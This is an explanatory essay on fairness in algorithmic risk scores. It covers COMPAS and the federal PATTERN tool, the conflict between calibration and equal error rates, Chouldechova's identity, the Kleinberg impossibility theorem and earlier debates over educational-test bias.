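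Making the predictions worse can also equalize false positive rates. In Corbett-Davies and Goel's model of violent reoffending, the AUC was slightly higher for Black defendants (0.76) than for white ones (0.75), although people usually suspect that a group with more false positives has poorer data. They then deliberately made the scores for Black defendants less accurate by merging low-risk and high-risk people into increasingly large sets and giving everyone in a set its average risk. At a threshold of 25%, the false positive rates became equal only when the AUC for Black defendants had dropped to 0.57, barely better than guessing. A court using those scores would have detained Black defendants largely by chance.

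These examples are good evidence that unequal error rates alone don't show that a score is biased or that one group faces a lower threshold. The errors are still harmful, and the 240 people in group A have the same complaint whatever the cause. A person's risk here means the rate of the event among people who look the same in the data. A group's base rate fixes its average risk, but the spread around that average depends on what information people choose to give the tool.

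### How a calibrated score can discriminate

A score can be calibrated even if it ignores everything except group membership. If a tool gave each person their group's overall rate, 44% for group A and 28% for group B, it would be perfectly calibrated, and a threshold of 40% would flag everyone in group A and no one in group B. Few agencies would use such a tool, but a lender can do something similar without mentioning race.

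Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a bank that wants to avoid lending to Black applicants, so it scores people only by zip code. Black and white applicants from the same area default at similar rates, but more of the Black applicants live in areas where defaults are common. The following numbers are invented. The bank refuses anyone whose predicted risk of default is above 20%. Within each neighbourhood, the mix of safe and risky applicants is the same for both races.

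| | South | North |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 750 | 250 |
| White applicants | 250 | 750 |
| Applicants whose income and credit history imply a 5% risk | 500 | 900 |
| Applicants whose income and credit history imply a 55% risk | 500 | 100 |
| **Default rate** | **30%** | **10%** |

The bank gives everyone in South a score of 30% and everyone in North a score of 10%. Both scores are correct for Black and for white applicants, so the bank passes any test of calibration by race. It refuses everyone in South, including 75% of Black applicants and 25% of white ones. If it had looked at income and credit history, it would have refused 40% of Black applicants and 20% of white ones. It turns away 375 Black applicants with a risk of 5% and lends to 100 people in North with a risk of 55%. Both decisions lose the bank money, so economists would call this discrimination and not merely caution.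 American lenders once did much the same thing, known as redlining, which is now illegal.

A court could also discriminate by ignoring information about the group it wants to favour. In an example from Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 20% of Black defendants and 20% of white defendants reoffend, and the court detains anyone with a risk score above 30%. It uses earlier arrests to give Black defendants scores of 10%, 20% or 40%, but gives every white defendant 20%. The scores are calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, yet the court detains some Black defendants and no white ones.

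Nobody can detect either scheme from scores and outcomes alone, because a score that clusters around the average looks the same whether the designer threw information away or never had it. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found no evidence that any organisation had done this on purpose, but carelessness could have a similar effect. Their standard statistical model predicted slightly better than the COMPAS violence score in Broward County, with an AUC of 0.75 rather than 0.73. An auditor needs to make a similar check by adding the information that the tool left out and seeing whose estimated risk changes. This requires the underlying records, which developers do not always disclose.

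*Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues that calibration is necessary for a fair procedure but not sufficient, since a decision based on a calibrated score can still use a badly chosen threshold or be needlessly inaccurate.

### Why ordinary training tends to produce calibration

Developers often get approximate calibration without trying. Most methods for training a risk score minimize its average error on past cases. A common measure of error is the squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Suppose a tool gives a score of 60% to some people in group A, but only half of them have the event. Their average squared error is 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26. Changing their score to 50% reduces it to 0.25. Correcting miscalibration thus reduces the error, so a training method that can distinguish these people from the rest will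 tend to do it.

Liu and colleagues turn this reasoning into a bound. They compare a score's average error with that of the best possible score based on the same information plus group membership, and call the difference the excess risk. With squared error, the average gap between the scores and the actual rates in each group is at most

4 × √(excess risk)

An excess risk of 0.0001 therefore guarantees an average gap of no more than 4 percentage points. The guarantee is weaker for small groups, because a large error for a few people barely affects the overall average. For a single group that makes up a share *q* of the population, the bound is 2 × √(excess risk/*q*). If the group is 4% of the population, the same excess risk allows a gap of up to 10 percentage points.

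The bound doesn't require the tool to use group membership as an input. Liu and colleagues trained scores on the Broward County records and on a standard dataset called Adult, and found them fairly close to calibrated for many groups, including some defined by an attribute the score did not use. Other features can carry much of the same information. Corbett-Davies and colleagues, for instance, found that adding race to their Broward County model did not improve its AUC.

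The excess risk can still be large for two reasons, and more training data cannot fix either. First, the available features may not reveal group membership even though it helps to predict the event. This is a plausible explanation for why COMPAS overstates women's risk. Second, the model may be too simple to represent how risk varies.

Liu and colleagues argue that if ordinary training already favours calibration, a calibrated score is no sign that the developers did anything about fairness. In their view, people should be content with calibration as a standard only if they are comfortable with ordinary training in the same setting. Liu and colleagues also prove that, where base rates differ and outcomes are uncertain, scores close to the best possible must violate a version of error-rate balance that compares average scores.

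### PATTERN in US federal prisons

PATTERN, the risk assessment used in US federal prisons, falls short even on calibration. The First Step Act of 2018 required the prison system to adopt such an assessment. PATTERN, short for Prisoner Assessment Tool Targeting Estimated Risk and Needs, adds up points for facts such as age, criminal history, misconduct in prison and completed programmes. It has separate versions for men and women, and for any recidivism and violent recidivism. Eligible prisoners earn up to 10 days of credit for every 30 days of programmes they complete. Those rated minimum or low risk for both any recidivism and violent recidivism can earn another five, so a false positive can mean more time in prison.

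The National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) followed 40,293 people who left federal prison in the year to September 2019. Recidivism meant a new arrest or a return to federal custody within three years, leaving out most traffic offences. These are the results for men on the general tool, counting medium and high risk as flagged:

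| | White | Black | Hispanic | Native American | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 43% | 50% | 42% | 72% | 28% |
| Share flagged | 38% | 59% | 39% | 65% | 26% |
| Precision | 72% | 66% | 66% | 83% | 67% |
| False positive rate | 19% | 41% | 23% | 41% | 12% |
| False negative rate | 37% | 23% | 39% | 25% | 37% |
| Recidivism compared with white men who have the same score, in percentage points | – | −6.6 | −4.3 | +12.5 | −9.3 |

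The last row tests calibration. At the same score, Black, Hispanic and Asian men reoffended less often than white men, and Native American men reoffended much more often. All four differences are statistically significant. PATTERN thus overstated Black men's risk of reoffending relative to white men's, a fault that Flores and colleagues had looked for in COMPAS and not found. It also understated the risk for Native American men, 53% of whom reoffended after a minimum or low rating. The results for women were similar, with a gap of −7.9 points for Black women and +11.1 for Native American women, although the sample included only 248 Native American women.

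The gap has grown for Black men and women over successive groups of released prisoners. PATTERN does not include race, so if the same history predicts new arrests differently for different racial groups, a single points scale cannot adjust for the difference. That would fit Liu and colleagues' account of when calibration fails, but the National Institute of Justice did not test this explanation.

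The violence tool had the opposite calibration error, understating Black men's relative risk. Black men were 4.9 points more likely to be arrested for violence than white men with the same score. Yet their false positive rate was 47%, compared with 29% for white men. Someone who looked only at false positive rates would wrongly conclude that this tool, like the other, overstated Black men's relative risk. Raising Black men's violence scores to correct the calibration would widen the gap in false positive rates.

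The Justice Department changed the boundaries between the general tool's risk levels in 2022, which reduced the racial disparity in ratings. But new boundaries cannot make a score mean the same thing in every group. The prison system has also begun working with the University of California, Berkeley, on data that would let it predict new convictions instead of arrests. The National Institute of Justice thinks predicting convictions might remove part of the miscalibration, but in 2024 it did not know when the data would be ready.

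## Why equal precision and equal error rates exclude each other

Conflicts like the one between calibration and equal false positive rates in PATTERN's violence score follow from a short equation that Chouldechova derived while studying COMPAS. The equation relates a group's base rate to the tool's precision, false positive rate and false negative rate for that group, so any three of these values determine the fourth.

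### From four cells to one equation

The invented tool flagged 300 of 1,000 defendants, and 200 of the 1,000 would be arrested again. Its false negative rate was 40%, so it flagged 60% of those 200, or 120 people. Its precision was also 40%, which means 1.5 wrong flags for every right one, or 180 wrong flags in total. The other 800 defendants would not be arrested again, so the false positive rate was 180/800 = 22.5%. The base rate, the precision and the false negative rate together determine the false positive rate.

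The same steps work for any group of *N* people with a base rate of *p*:

1. The event occurs for *p* × *N* people, and the tool flags a share 1 − FNR of them. So TP = *p* × *N* × (1 − FNR).
2. Precision (PPV) is the share of flags that are right, so each true positive comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. So FP = TP × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
3. The event does not occur for (1 − *p*) × *N* people. So FPR = FP / [(1 − *p*) × *N*].

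Putting the first two lines into the third cancels *N* and leaves Chouldechova's identity:

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The first factor is the odds of the event in the group, the second is the number of wrong flags per right flag, and the third is recall.

Suppose a tool has the same precision and the same false negative rate in two groups. The second and third factors are then identical, so the false positive rates must be proportional to the odds of the event. With base rates of 10% and 40%, the odds are 1/9 and 2/3, so the false positive rate must be six times as high in the second group. Precision and both error rates therefore cannot all be equal if the base rates differ.

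### The exceptions

Equal base rates remove the conflict, and so does perfect prediction, although the identity only requires that the tool make no false positives. For example, a tool that flagged 60% of future offenders in each group and nobody else would have a precision of 100%, a false positive rate of zero and a false negative rate of 40% in both groups, whatever their base rates.

Even so, with base rates of 10% and 40%, about 4% of the people that tool cleared in the first group would go on to offend, compared with 21% in the second. Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of cleared people for whom the event does not occur. Benger and Ligett's *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness* uses a stricter standard that requires equal NPV as well as equal precision. For yes-or-no outcomes, a tool can meet that standard and also have equal error rates only if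 it predicts perfectly or the base rates are equal.

The remaining exception is a tool that flags nobody for whom the event occurs, and such a tool would be useless to a court. If it flags harmless people at the same rate in both groups, its precision is zero and its false negative rate is 100% in both, so all three measures match. If it flags nobody at all, the error rates match but precision is undefined, because there are no flags to check.

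Outcomes with more than two values allow less trivial exceptions. In an example equivalent to Benger and Ligett's, defendants have three court dates and miss each one independently, with a probability of 1/2 in one group and 1/4 in the other. The outcome is which dates a person misses, and a tool correctly predicts how many but not which. Among people who miss two dates, the three possible pairs are equally likely in both groups, so the prediction means the same thing in both groups. People with the same outcome also always get the same prediction. Most risk tools, however, predict only whether something will happen, which is an outcome with two values.

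### The identity in the COMPAS data

ProPublica's counts for Broward County give these values:

| | Black defendants | White defendants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of a new arrest | 1,901/1,795 = 1.06 | 966/1,488 = 0.65 | 1.63 |
| Wrong flags per right flag | 805/1,369 = 0.59 | 349/505 = 0.69 | 0.85 |
| Recall | 1,369/1,901 = 0.72 | 505/966 = 0.52 | 1.38 |
| **False positive rate (product of the three)** | **805/1,795 = 44.8%** | **349/1,488 = 23.5%** | **1.91** |

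ProPublica found that the false positive rate was almost twice as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The last column breaks this ratio into three factors. The difference in base rates contributes a factor of 1.63. COMPAS also flagged a larger share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders, which contributes a factor of 1.38, and its slightly better precision for Black defendants reduces the product by 15%.

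The identity also shows what would have happened if COMPAS had treated the groups equally on some of the measures. The values held equal here are close to its actual averages:

| Held equal in both groups | What follows for Black defendants | What follows for white defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Precision 61%, FNR 38% | FPR 42% | FPR 26% |
| FPR 32%, FNR 37% | Precision 68% | Precision 56% |
| Precision 61%, NPV 69% | FPR 53%, FNR 20% | FPR 17%, FNR 58% |

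In the first row, the tool satisfies Northpointe's standard and misses the same share of reoffenders in each group, yet the false positive rates still differ by 16 points, compared with the actual gap of 21. In the second row, the tool satisfies ProPublica's standard, but a flag becomes much less reliable for white defendants than for Black ones. Northpointe could have objected that too many of the flagged white defendants did not reoffend.

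The third row follows a model by the computer scientist Downey (2018), who held both predictive values at their overall levels and let the base rate vary. This produces a 36-point gap in false positive rates, much larger than the real one. The real gap was smaller because COMPAS's NPV differed between the groups, at 65% for Black defendants and 71% for white defendants. Downey calls COMPAS "tempered" because its error rates vary less with the base rate than equal predictive values would require, and its predictive values vary less than equal error rates would require. COMPAS met neither standard exactly, and the disparity was spread across several measures.

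The conflict remains after Barenstein's correction of the data. Both groups' base rates fall, but the ratio between their odds of reoffending rises from 1.6 to about 1.8.

### The identity applies to people too

The derivation holds however the flags are produced. If a court tossed a coin for each defendant in Broward County, it would flag about half of the reoffenders and half of the non-reoffenders in both groups. The error rates would be equal, but about 51% of the flags would be correct for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) note in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that a related theorem likewise holds for human decision-makers as well as algorithms.

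Human predictions also have unequal error rates. Dressel and Farid asked people to predict whether defendants in the COMPAS data would reoffend. According to Pacific Standard's *Does Big Data Belong in Courtrooms?*, the false positive rate was close to 40% for Black defendants and below 30% for white defendants, similar to the rates for COMPAS. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* repeated the experiment and largely confirmed its main result, with an accuracy of 64% for people and 65% for COMPAS. Replacing the software with a judge would therefore not remove the conflict between equal precision and equal error rates.

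Chouldechova describes the unequal error rates as a direct consequence of using a tool with predictive parity on groups with different base rates. That is right in the sense that some inequality was unavoidable at equal precision. But the identity does not show that the gap had to be 21 points, or even that the false positive rate had to be higher for Black defendants, since the inequality could have appeared in the false negative rate instead. The identity also holds whatever the designer's motives, even for a tool designed to harm Black defendants, so a vendor cannot use it as evidence that a tool is well designed.

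### Choosing which two measures to equalise

Four cells that must add up to the whole group leave three numbers free. The base rate is one of them, and a court cannot choose it, so it can set only two measures for each group. Chouldechova lists the three ways of doing this. The next table applies them to Black defendants in Broward County, setting two measures to the values for white defendants and calculating the third:

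| | FPR | FNR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| White defendants, actual | 23% | 48% | 59% |
| Black defendants, actual | 45% | 28% | 63% |
| Black defendants, equal precision and FPR | 23% | **68%** | 59% |
| Black defendants, equal precision and FNR | **38%** | 48% | 59% |
| Black defendants, equal FPR and FNR | 23% | 48% | **70%** |

Equalising precision and the false positive rate would mean missing about two-thirds of Black reoffenders. In the sample that Flores and colleagues analysed, flagging Black defendants only if they had high scores gave a false positive rate of 14% and a false negative rate of 62%, both lower than the rates in the table. To produce the table's rates, a court would have to use the score badly, passing over some high-risk Black defendants and flagging lower-risk ones instead.

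The second option has the same problem. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that equal recall is compatible with predictive parity even when base rates differ, but advises practitioners to consider the resulting difference in false positive rates before requiring both. COMPAS has nearly the same ROC curve for Black and white defendants, so equal recall would normally give the two groups nearly equal false positive rates. But if precision is also equal, the identity requires the false positive rate to be 1.63 times as high for Black defendants. The court could only achieve this by making its predictions for Black defendants worse than the score allows.

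The shared curve also explains which group has the higher false positive rate in practice. Equal precision requires a lower ratio of recall to false positive rate in the group with the higher base rate. On a typical ROC curve, this ratio falls as the threshold falls and the tool flags more people. The group with the higher base rate is therefore further along the curve, with a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate.

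Chouldechova thinks the third option, which gives up equal precision, may be preferable in some cases. A court could achieve it by using a higher threshold for Black defendants. This would not require ranking defendants less accurately, but some Black defendants would go unflagged with scores that would get white defendants flagged. A court could also compromise by accepting a limited precision gap. If it kept the false negative rate at 48% for both groups and accepted a gap of 5 percentage points, the false positive rate for Black defendants would fall from 38% to 31%. With a gap of 10 points, it would fall to 25%, almost the same as for white defendants.

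Equalizing error rates does not necessarily reduce mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulates a calibrated score for two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. No common threshold equalizes their error rates, but lowering the threshold for the second group does. Both groups then have a false positive rate of 26.9% and a false negative rate of about 27%. This equality comes from flagging more harmless people in the second group. By the identity, about 73% of flags are then correct in the first group and 54% in the second.

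Requiring equal selection rates as well adds further conflicts. If a tool has the same recall and false positive rate in both groups, it flags a share FPR + *p* × (recall − FPR) of each, where *p* is the group's base rate. These shares are equal only if the base rates are equal or the tool flags reoffenders and non-reoffenders at the same rate. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) summarises the wider literature as showing that, when base rates differ, any two of equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration are incompatible.

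### From error rates to penalties

Chouldechova also works out what unequal error rates cost defendants under a simple sentencing rule. Everyone who is flagged gets a heavier penalty *H*, and everyone else gets a lighter penalty *L*. A person who will not reoffend gets the heavier penalty with a probability equal to the false positive rate, so the average penalty for such people is *L* + (*H* − *L*) × FPR. Subtracting one group's average from the other's gives

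gap among non-reoffenders = (*H* − *L*) × (difference in FPR)

Suppose flagged defendants spend 100 days in jail and the rest are released. With the COMPAS error rates, Black defendants who would not reoffend would spend an average of 44.8 days in jail and white ones 23.5, a gap of about 21 days. Black defendants who would reoffend would spend an average of 72 days in jail and white ones 52. This 20-day gap is the 100-day difference in penalty times the difference in recall. Black defendants would therefore receive heavier penalties on average whether or not they went on to reoffend. Black defendants who would not reoffend would spend only about seven days less in jail, on average, than white defendants who would.

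Chouldechova tested the idea on the Broward County records with sentence ranges based on Pennsylvania's guidelines. She could not calculate each person's prior record score from the data, so she gave everyone the same one. Under her first rule, flagged defendants received the maximum sentence and the others the minimum. Her second rule had no sharp cut-off and raised the sentence steadily with the COMPAS score. Under both rules, Black defendants received longer average sentences than white defendants with the same outcome at every level of charge except the most serious, where there were too few cases for a clear result.

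Longer criminal records do not fully explain the gap, as in ProPublica's regression. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants had 2.6 times the odds of white defendants of receiving a medium or high score. After Chouldechova adjusted for similar facts about each person, they still had 1.7 times the odds.

These calculations apply where being flagged leaves a person worse off. If a flag leads to housing support or treatment, as it can in Wisconsin, the group with more false positives receives more of that help.

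### If penalties change the base rates

Chouldechova treats the base rate as something a tool's designers cannot directly control. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, ask what happens if people change their behaviour in response to the consequences of being classified. In their model, people choose whether to comply with a rule, and an authority then classifies them from imperfect evidence. The stakes are the difference between the consequences of a favourable decision and an unfavourable one. Complying is worthwhile if its burden is no greater than the stakes multiplied by how much it improves the chance of a favourable decision.

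The authority first equalises the error rates, adding randomness to its decisions if necessary. It then adjusts the stakes for each group until both comply at the same rate. This makes the base rates equal, and therefore precision too, so the conflict disappears. But the same decision may now have different consequences for members of different groups. If compliance is systematically harder for one group, the stakes have to differ. In other cases, equal stakes can work, though sometimes only by making compliance less attractive than it would be without classification.

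Penn and Patty have in mind tax compliance and eligibility for benefits, where people can anticipate how the authority will judge their actions. Their model fits bail decisions poorly, because the court scores defendants before the behaviour it wants to predict. A court using the same remedy would have to threaten defendants of one race with harsher consequences than defendants of another for the same flag.

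## The impossibility theorem for risk scores

Chouldechova's identity is about flags, so it applies only once somebody has chosen a threshold. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result about the scores themselves. Their theorem has three conditions:

- **Calibration within groups:** a score of *s* means a risk of *s* in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class:** people for whom the event occurs have the same average score in both groups.
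- **Balance for the negative class:** people for whom it does not occur have the same average score in both groups.

If a score is not calibrated, a judge has a reason to treat two people with the same score differently because of their group. The balance conditions compare the average scores of people in different groups who go on to behave the same way. If people who do not reoffend have higher average scores in one group than in the other, their behavior does not justify the difference. These conditions correspond to equal false negative and false positive rates for yes-or-no predictions.

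The theorem is that if the base rates differ, only a perfect predictor can meet all three conditions. This holds however the tool arrives at its scores, whether or not it uses group membership.

### The proof

Let *p* be a group's base rate, *y* the average score of its members for whom the event occurs, and *x* the average score of the rest.

1. In a calibrated score, a group's scores add up to its number of events. If 600 people score 60%, their scores add up to 360, and 360 of them have the event. The same is true at every other score, so the average score in the whole group is *p*.
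2. That average is also a mixture of *x* and *y*, so *p* × *y* + (1 − *p*) × *x* = *p*.
3. Rearranging gives *x* = (1 − *y*) × *p*/(1 − *p*).
4. Now suppose that *x* and *y* are the same in both groups. Then (1 − *y*) multiplied by the odds of the event must also be the same in both. The odds differ, so 1 − *y* must be zero, which makes *y* = 1 and *x* = 0.
5. Scores cannot go above 1 or below 0. An average of 1 therefore means that everyone who has the event scores 1, and an average of 0 means that everyone else scores 0.

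In the two-score example, the averages are:

| Average score | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone (equals the base rate) | 440/1,000 = 44% | 280/1,000 = 28% |
| People for whom the event does not occur (*x*) | 208/560 = 37% | 176/720 = 24% |
| People for whom the event occurs (*y*) | 232/440 = 53% | 104/280 = 37% |

The harmless members of group A score as high, on average, as the members of group B who have the event.

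The numerators also show why this happens. A perfect tool would give the 440 people in group A who have the event scores totaling 440. This tool gives them only 232, and the missing 208 goes to the harmless people. A calibrated score always makes up the shortfall this way. In a group with a higher base rate, fewer harmless people share each unit of shortfall, so each of them gets more of it.

A more accurate tool narrows the gap but cannot close it. Suppose that people who have the event get the same average score in both groups. Calibration then fixes the average for everyone else:

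| Average score if the event occurs, both groups | Average for harmless people, group A | Average for harmless people, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 31% | 16% |
| 80% | 16% | 8% |
| 95% | 3.9% | 1.9% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

Because the odds of the event are about twice as high in group A as in group B, group A's figure is about twice group B's in every row except the last, where the two are equal.

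The theorem applies even without discrimination. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a disease that a larger share of women than men carry. Any imperfect test that estimates a person's chance of being a carrier must either be miscalibrated for at least one sex or give different average estimates to male and female carriers, or to male and female non-carriers.

### When the base rates are equal

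When groups have equal base rates, a tool can meet all three conditions by giving everyone the base rate as a score. That score doesn't distinguish riskier people from less risky ones. A more informative score sometimes meets the conditions too, but it can be impossible to find one.

Group B, for instance, has the same base rate as a group in which everyone's risk is 28%. A calibrated tool must give everyone in that second group a score of 28%, so the average score among those who have the event is also 28%. In group B, that average is 37%. A calibrated tool can lower it to 28% only by giving everyone in group B a score of 28% too, which discards all the information that separated higher-risk members from lower-risk ones.

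Kleinberg and colleagues work out when there is a better option than the uninformative score. Suppose one informative, calibrated score gives people who have the event a higher average in the first group, and another gives them a higher average in the second. A random mixture of the two can then balance the averages. Without such a pair, only the uninformative score balances them. Mixing requires giving different scores to people with identical records. If an agency forbids that, deciding whether an informative solution exists is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

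### Allowing small violations

No real score meets the conditions exactly, so Kleinberg and colleagues also proved a version with a tolerance. Suppose that all three conditions hold to within a relative error of ε. Then either the base rates differ by no more than *f*(ε), or people who have the event average at least 1 − *f*(ε) in both groups, where

*f*(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

With a tolerance of 1%, *f* is 10.5 percentage points. The base rates in ProPublica's data differ by 12 points, which is more than *f*, so a tool that met all three conditions to within 1% would have to give people who were arrested again an average score of at least 89.5%, far beyond what tools like COMPAS can do. With a tolerance of 5%, *f* rises to about 32 points, which is more than the gap in base rates, so the theorem no longer rules anything out in Broward County. The theorem shows that near-perfect fairness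 requires near-perfect prediction, but it is too loose to show how close a real tool could come to meeting all three conditions. *The Pokémon Theorem* has a sharper version, in which the permitted error in prediction shrinks in direct proportion to the tolerance.

### Scores and flags

Neither the theorem nor Chouldechova's identity is a special case of the other. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that their theorem covers yes-or-no tools if each label is treated as a score equal to the share of people with that label who have the event. The theorem then rules out one of the exceptions the identity allows, a tool that flags 60% of future offenders in each group and nobody else. If the base rates differ, the people this tool clears have a different risk in each group, so their calibrated scores differ too. Everyone who will not offend is among the people cleared, so the average score of non-offenders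 differs between groups, which violates one of the theorem's fairness conditions.

Equal average scores do not guarantee equal error rates. Nielsen and Stewart (2024), in *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms*, separate three conditions that different authors call "equalized odds". One requires equal averages, as in the theorem, and another requires equal error rates at a chosen threshold, which was ProPublica's concern. The strictest requires people with the same outcome to have the same distribution of scores in both groups. It implies the other two, but neither of those implies the other. Suppose two people in one group reoffend, with scores of 1/3 and 2/3, and one person in another group reoffends, with a score of 1/2. The averages are equal, but a threshold of 0.4 misses one of the two reoffenders in the first group and none in the second.

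The theorem allows a court to keep a calibrated score and still equalize the error rates of its decisions by using a different threshold for each group, as the simulation in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* did. The identity still applies to the resulting flags, so their precision will differ between groups.

### Adding equal selection rates

Many people would also like a tool to flag the same share of each group. For a score, this means that the same share of each group is above every possible threshold. Machine-learning papers call this requirement "independence". They use "separation" for equal error rates at every threshold, and "sufficiency" for the weaker form of calibration, in which a score need only mean the same thing in both groups. *The Pokémon Theorem* sets out what remains possible for each pair when base rates differ:

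| Requirements | What can meet both |
|---|---|
| Equal selection rates and equal error rates | Only a score that carries no information about the event |
| Equal error rates and calibration | Only a perfect score |
| Equal selection rates and calibration | No score at all |

The first row extends the earlier result about flags. At any one threshold, a tool with equal error rates can have equal selection rates only if it flags people who will have the event at the same rate as people who won't. If that is true at every threshold, the score doesn't help predict who will have the event.

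The impossibility theorem also limits what engineers can achieve by cleaning the data. Some transform people's records to remove traces of group membership, hoping that any tool built on the transformed records will be fair. But if these records have the same distribution in each group, both overall and among people with the same outcome, they can no longer help predict the outcome.

The last row follows from the first step of the proof above. If the same share of each group were above every threshold, the groups' average scores would be equal, but a calibrated score averages 44% in group A and 28% in group B. Perfect prediction would not remove this conflict, since a perfect tool would flag 44% of group A and 28% of group B.

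Equal selection rates conflict with calibration of the whole score, but not with equal precision at a single threshold. In the two-score example, a court could flag all 200 high scorers in group B and a random 200 of the 600 in group A. It would then flag 20% of each group, with 60% precision in both. The unfairness would instead be among the people it did not flag, since 40% of those in group A would have the event, compared with 20% in group B.

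The other qualification concerns sufficiency. A tool that gave 80% to everyone who will have the event and 75% to everyone else would satisfy sufficiency and have equal error rates at every threshold. Nielsen and Stewart use an example of this kind to argue that the two requirements are compatible. But such a tool already sorts people perfectly, and replacing 80% with 100% and 75% with 0% would make its predictions perfect.

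### Asking for less than calibration

Perhaps the theorem only shows that calibration is too strict a requirement. A tool that overstates everybody's risk by 10 points is inaccurate, but it does not obviously treat one group worse than the other. *An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces calibration with base rate tracking, a condition that the philosopher Eva had proposed earlier. It lets a group's average score differ from its base rate, provided the difference is the same in both groups. Adding 10 points to every score in the two-score example would break calibration but satisfy this condition, because the averages of 54% and 38% would each be 10 points above the group's base rate.

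The conflict remains. For any score,

average score − base rate = *x* − *p* × (*x* + 1 − *y*)

If the left-hand side, *x* and *y* are each the same in both groups, then *p* × (*x* + 1 − *y*) must be the same too. If the base rates differ, *x* + 1 − *y* must therefore be zero. Neither *x* nor 1 − *y* can be negative, so both are zero and prediction is perfect. Stewart and colleagues reach the same conclusion when the condition compares ratios of average score to base rate instead of differences.

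This strengthens the theorem, because it holds even if one regards calibration as a standard of accuracy and not of fairness. Base rate tracking requires only that the tool not exaggerate one group's average risk more than the other's, and even that is incompatible with balanced averages.

Nielsen and Stewart find a condition, "spanning", that is weak enough to avoid the conflict. It requires a group's base rate to lie between the lowest and highest scores its members receive. In one of their examples, two of the three people in the first group have the event, as do two of the four in the second. In each group, the tool gives a score of 1 to one person who has the event and 0 to everyone else. It misses half of the events in both groups and produces no false positives, so the error rates are equal although the base rates are 67% and 50%.

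Spanning rules out little. Any yes-or-no tool that flags at least one person and clears at least one in each group satisfies it, because every base rate lies between 0 and 1. Nielsen and Stewart accept that the condition is weak on its own, but defend it as necessary for fairness, not sufficient.

### The same conflict in educational testing

Psychologists who studied school and employment tests had found most of this by 1976. *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness* (Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2018) traces the psychologists' debate to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which led critics to ask whether standardized tests discriminated against Black applicants.

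In the late 1960s, T. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service defined a test as biased against a group if a single formula for predicting later performance from test scores gives predictions that are consistently too high or too low for that group. She compared SAT scores with college grades at three institutions and found little evidence of bias. Later, larger studies found that the SAT predicted higher grades for Black students than they went on to get.

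In 1971, Robert Thorndike objected that a test could pass Cleary's check and still make different kinds of errors for groups with different success rates. ProPublica made essentially the same complaint about COMPAS 45 years later. Thorndike proposed selecting people from each group in proportion to the number who would succeed. If 40% of one group and 20% of another would succeed, the test should select twice as large a share of the first group. He wrote that his definition and one based on individual predictions "will always be in conflict".

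Richard Darlington proved the point the same year by expressing the rival definitions as correlations. Each one fixes how strongly test scores may be correlated with group membership. Here the correlation between group and later performance is 0.2, the value Darlington used in his own graph:

| Definition | Permitted correlation between group and test score | If the test's correlation with performance is 0.5 | If it is 1 |
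|---|---|---|---|
| Cleary's | group–performance ÷ test–performance | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Thorndike's | group–performance | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| No link between group and score among people who perform equally well | group–performance × test–performance | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| No link between group and score at all | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the variables follow a normal distribution, Cleary's definition corresponds to sufficiency, the third to separation and the last to independence. The definitions of Cleary and Thorndike agree only if the test predicts perfectly or group membership is unrelated to performance, the same two exceptions that Kleinberg and colleagues found. The table also shows that, oddly, Cleary's definition lets a worse test's scores follow group membership more closely, and that a test whose correlation with performance is below 0.2 cannot satisfy the definition.

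Nancy Cole proposed in 1973 that a test should select the same share of each group's potentially successful applicants. Robert Linn described, but did not endorse, a rule under which the same share of the people selected from each group would succeed. In 1976, Petersen and Novick considered error-rate balance and a rule requiring both predictive values to be equal across groups. They rejected both rules because they thought each could be met only in unusual circumstances. Hutchinson and Mitchell point out that Petersen and Novick were wrong to think that equal error rates alone require equal base rates.

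Research on such definitions then almost stopped. Linn and Thorndike had concluded that choosing a definition meant choosing among values, a choice that could not be made statistically. Petersen and Novick wanted to replace the definitions with an explicit calculation of social harms and benefits. Many testing researchers turned to the more manageable job of finding individual questions that people of equal ability answered differently depending on their group. Cole wrote in 2001 that the field had never agreed on a method for deciding whether a test was fair.

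Even so, in 1981 the US Employment Service began, without public debate, to rank applicants only against others of the same ethnic group. This gives every group the same selection rate at any cut-off. But if job success rates differ between groups, the same rank cannot mean the same chance of success in every group. Congress banned the practice in 1991.

### The Pokémon theorem

*The Pokémon Theorem* (May 2026), by Daniel Matsui Smola and Alex Smola, gives a mathematical reason why the argument has lasted so long. It proves that no finite list of fairness criteria can certify that a tool is fair, because a tool that meets every criterion on the list may still violate another. The title refers to the Pokémon slogan about catching them all.

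Suppose everyone in one group has a risk of 40%, while in another group half of the people have a risk of 20% and half have a risk of 60%. A tool gives each person the correct score. The two groups have the same base rate and average score, and the tool is calibrated in both, but a threshold of 50% flags nobody in the first group and half of the second. An auditor could add a check at that threshold, but two other groups could pass all the checks and still differ in some other way.

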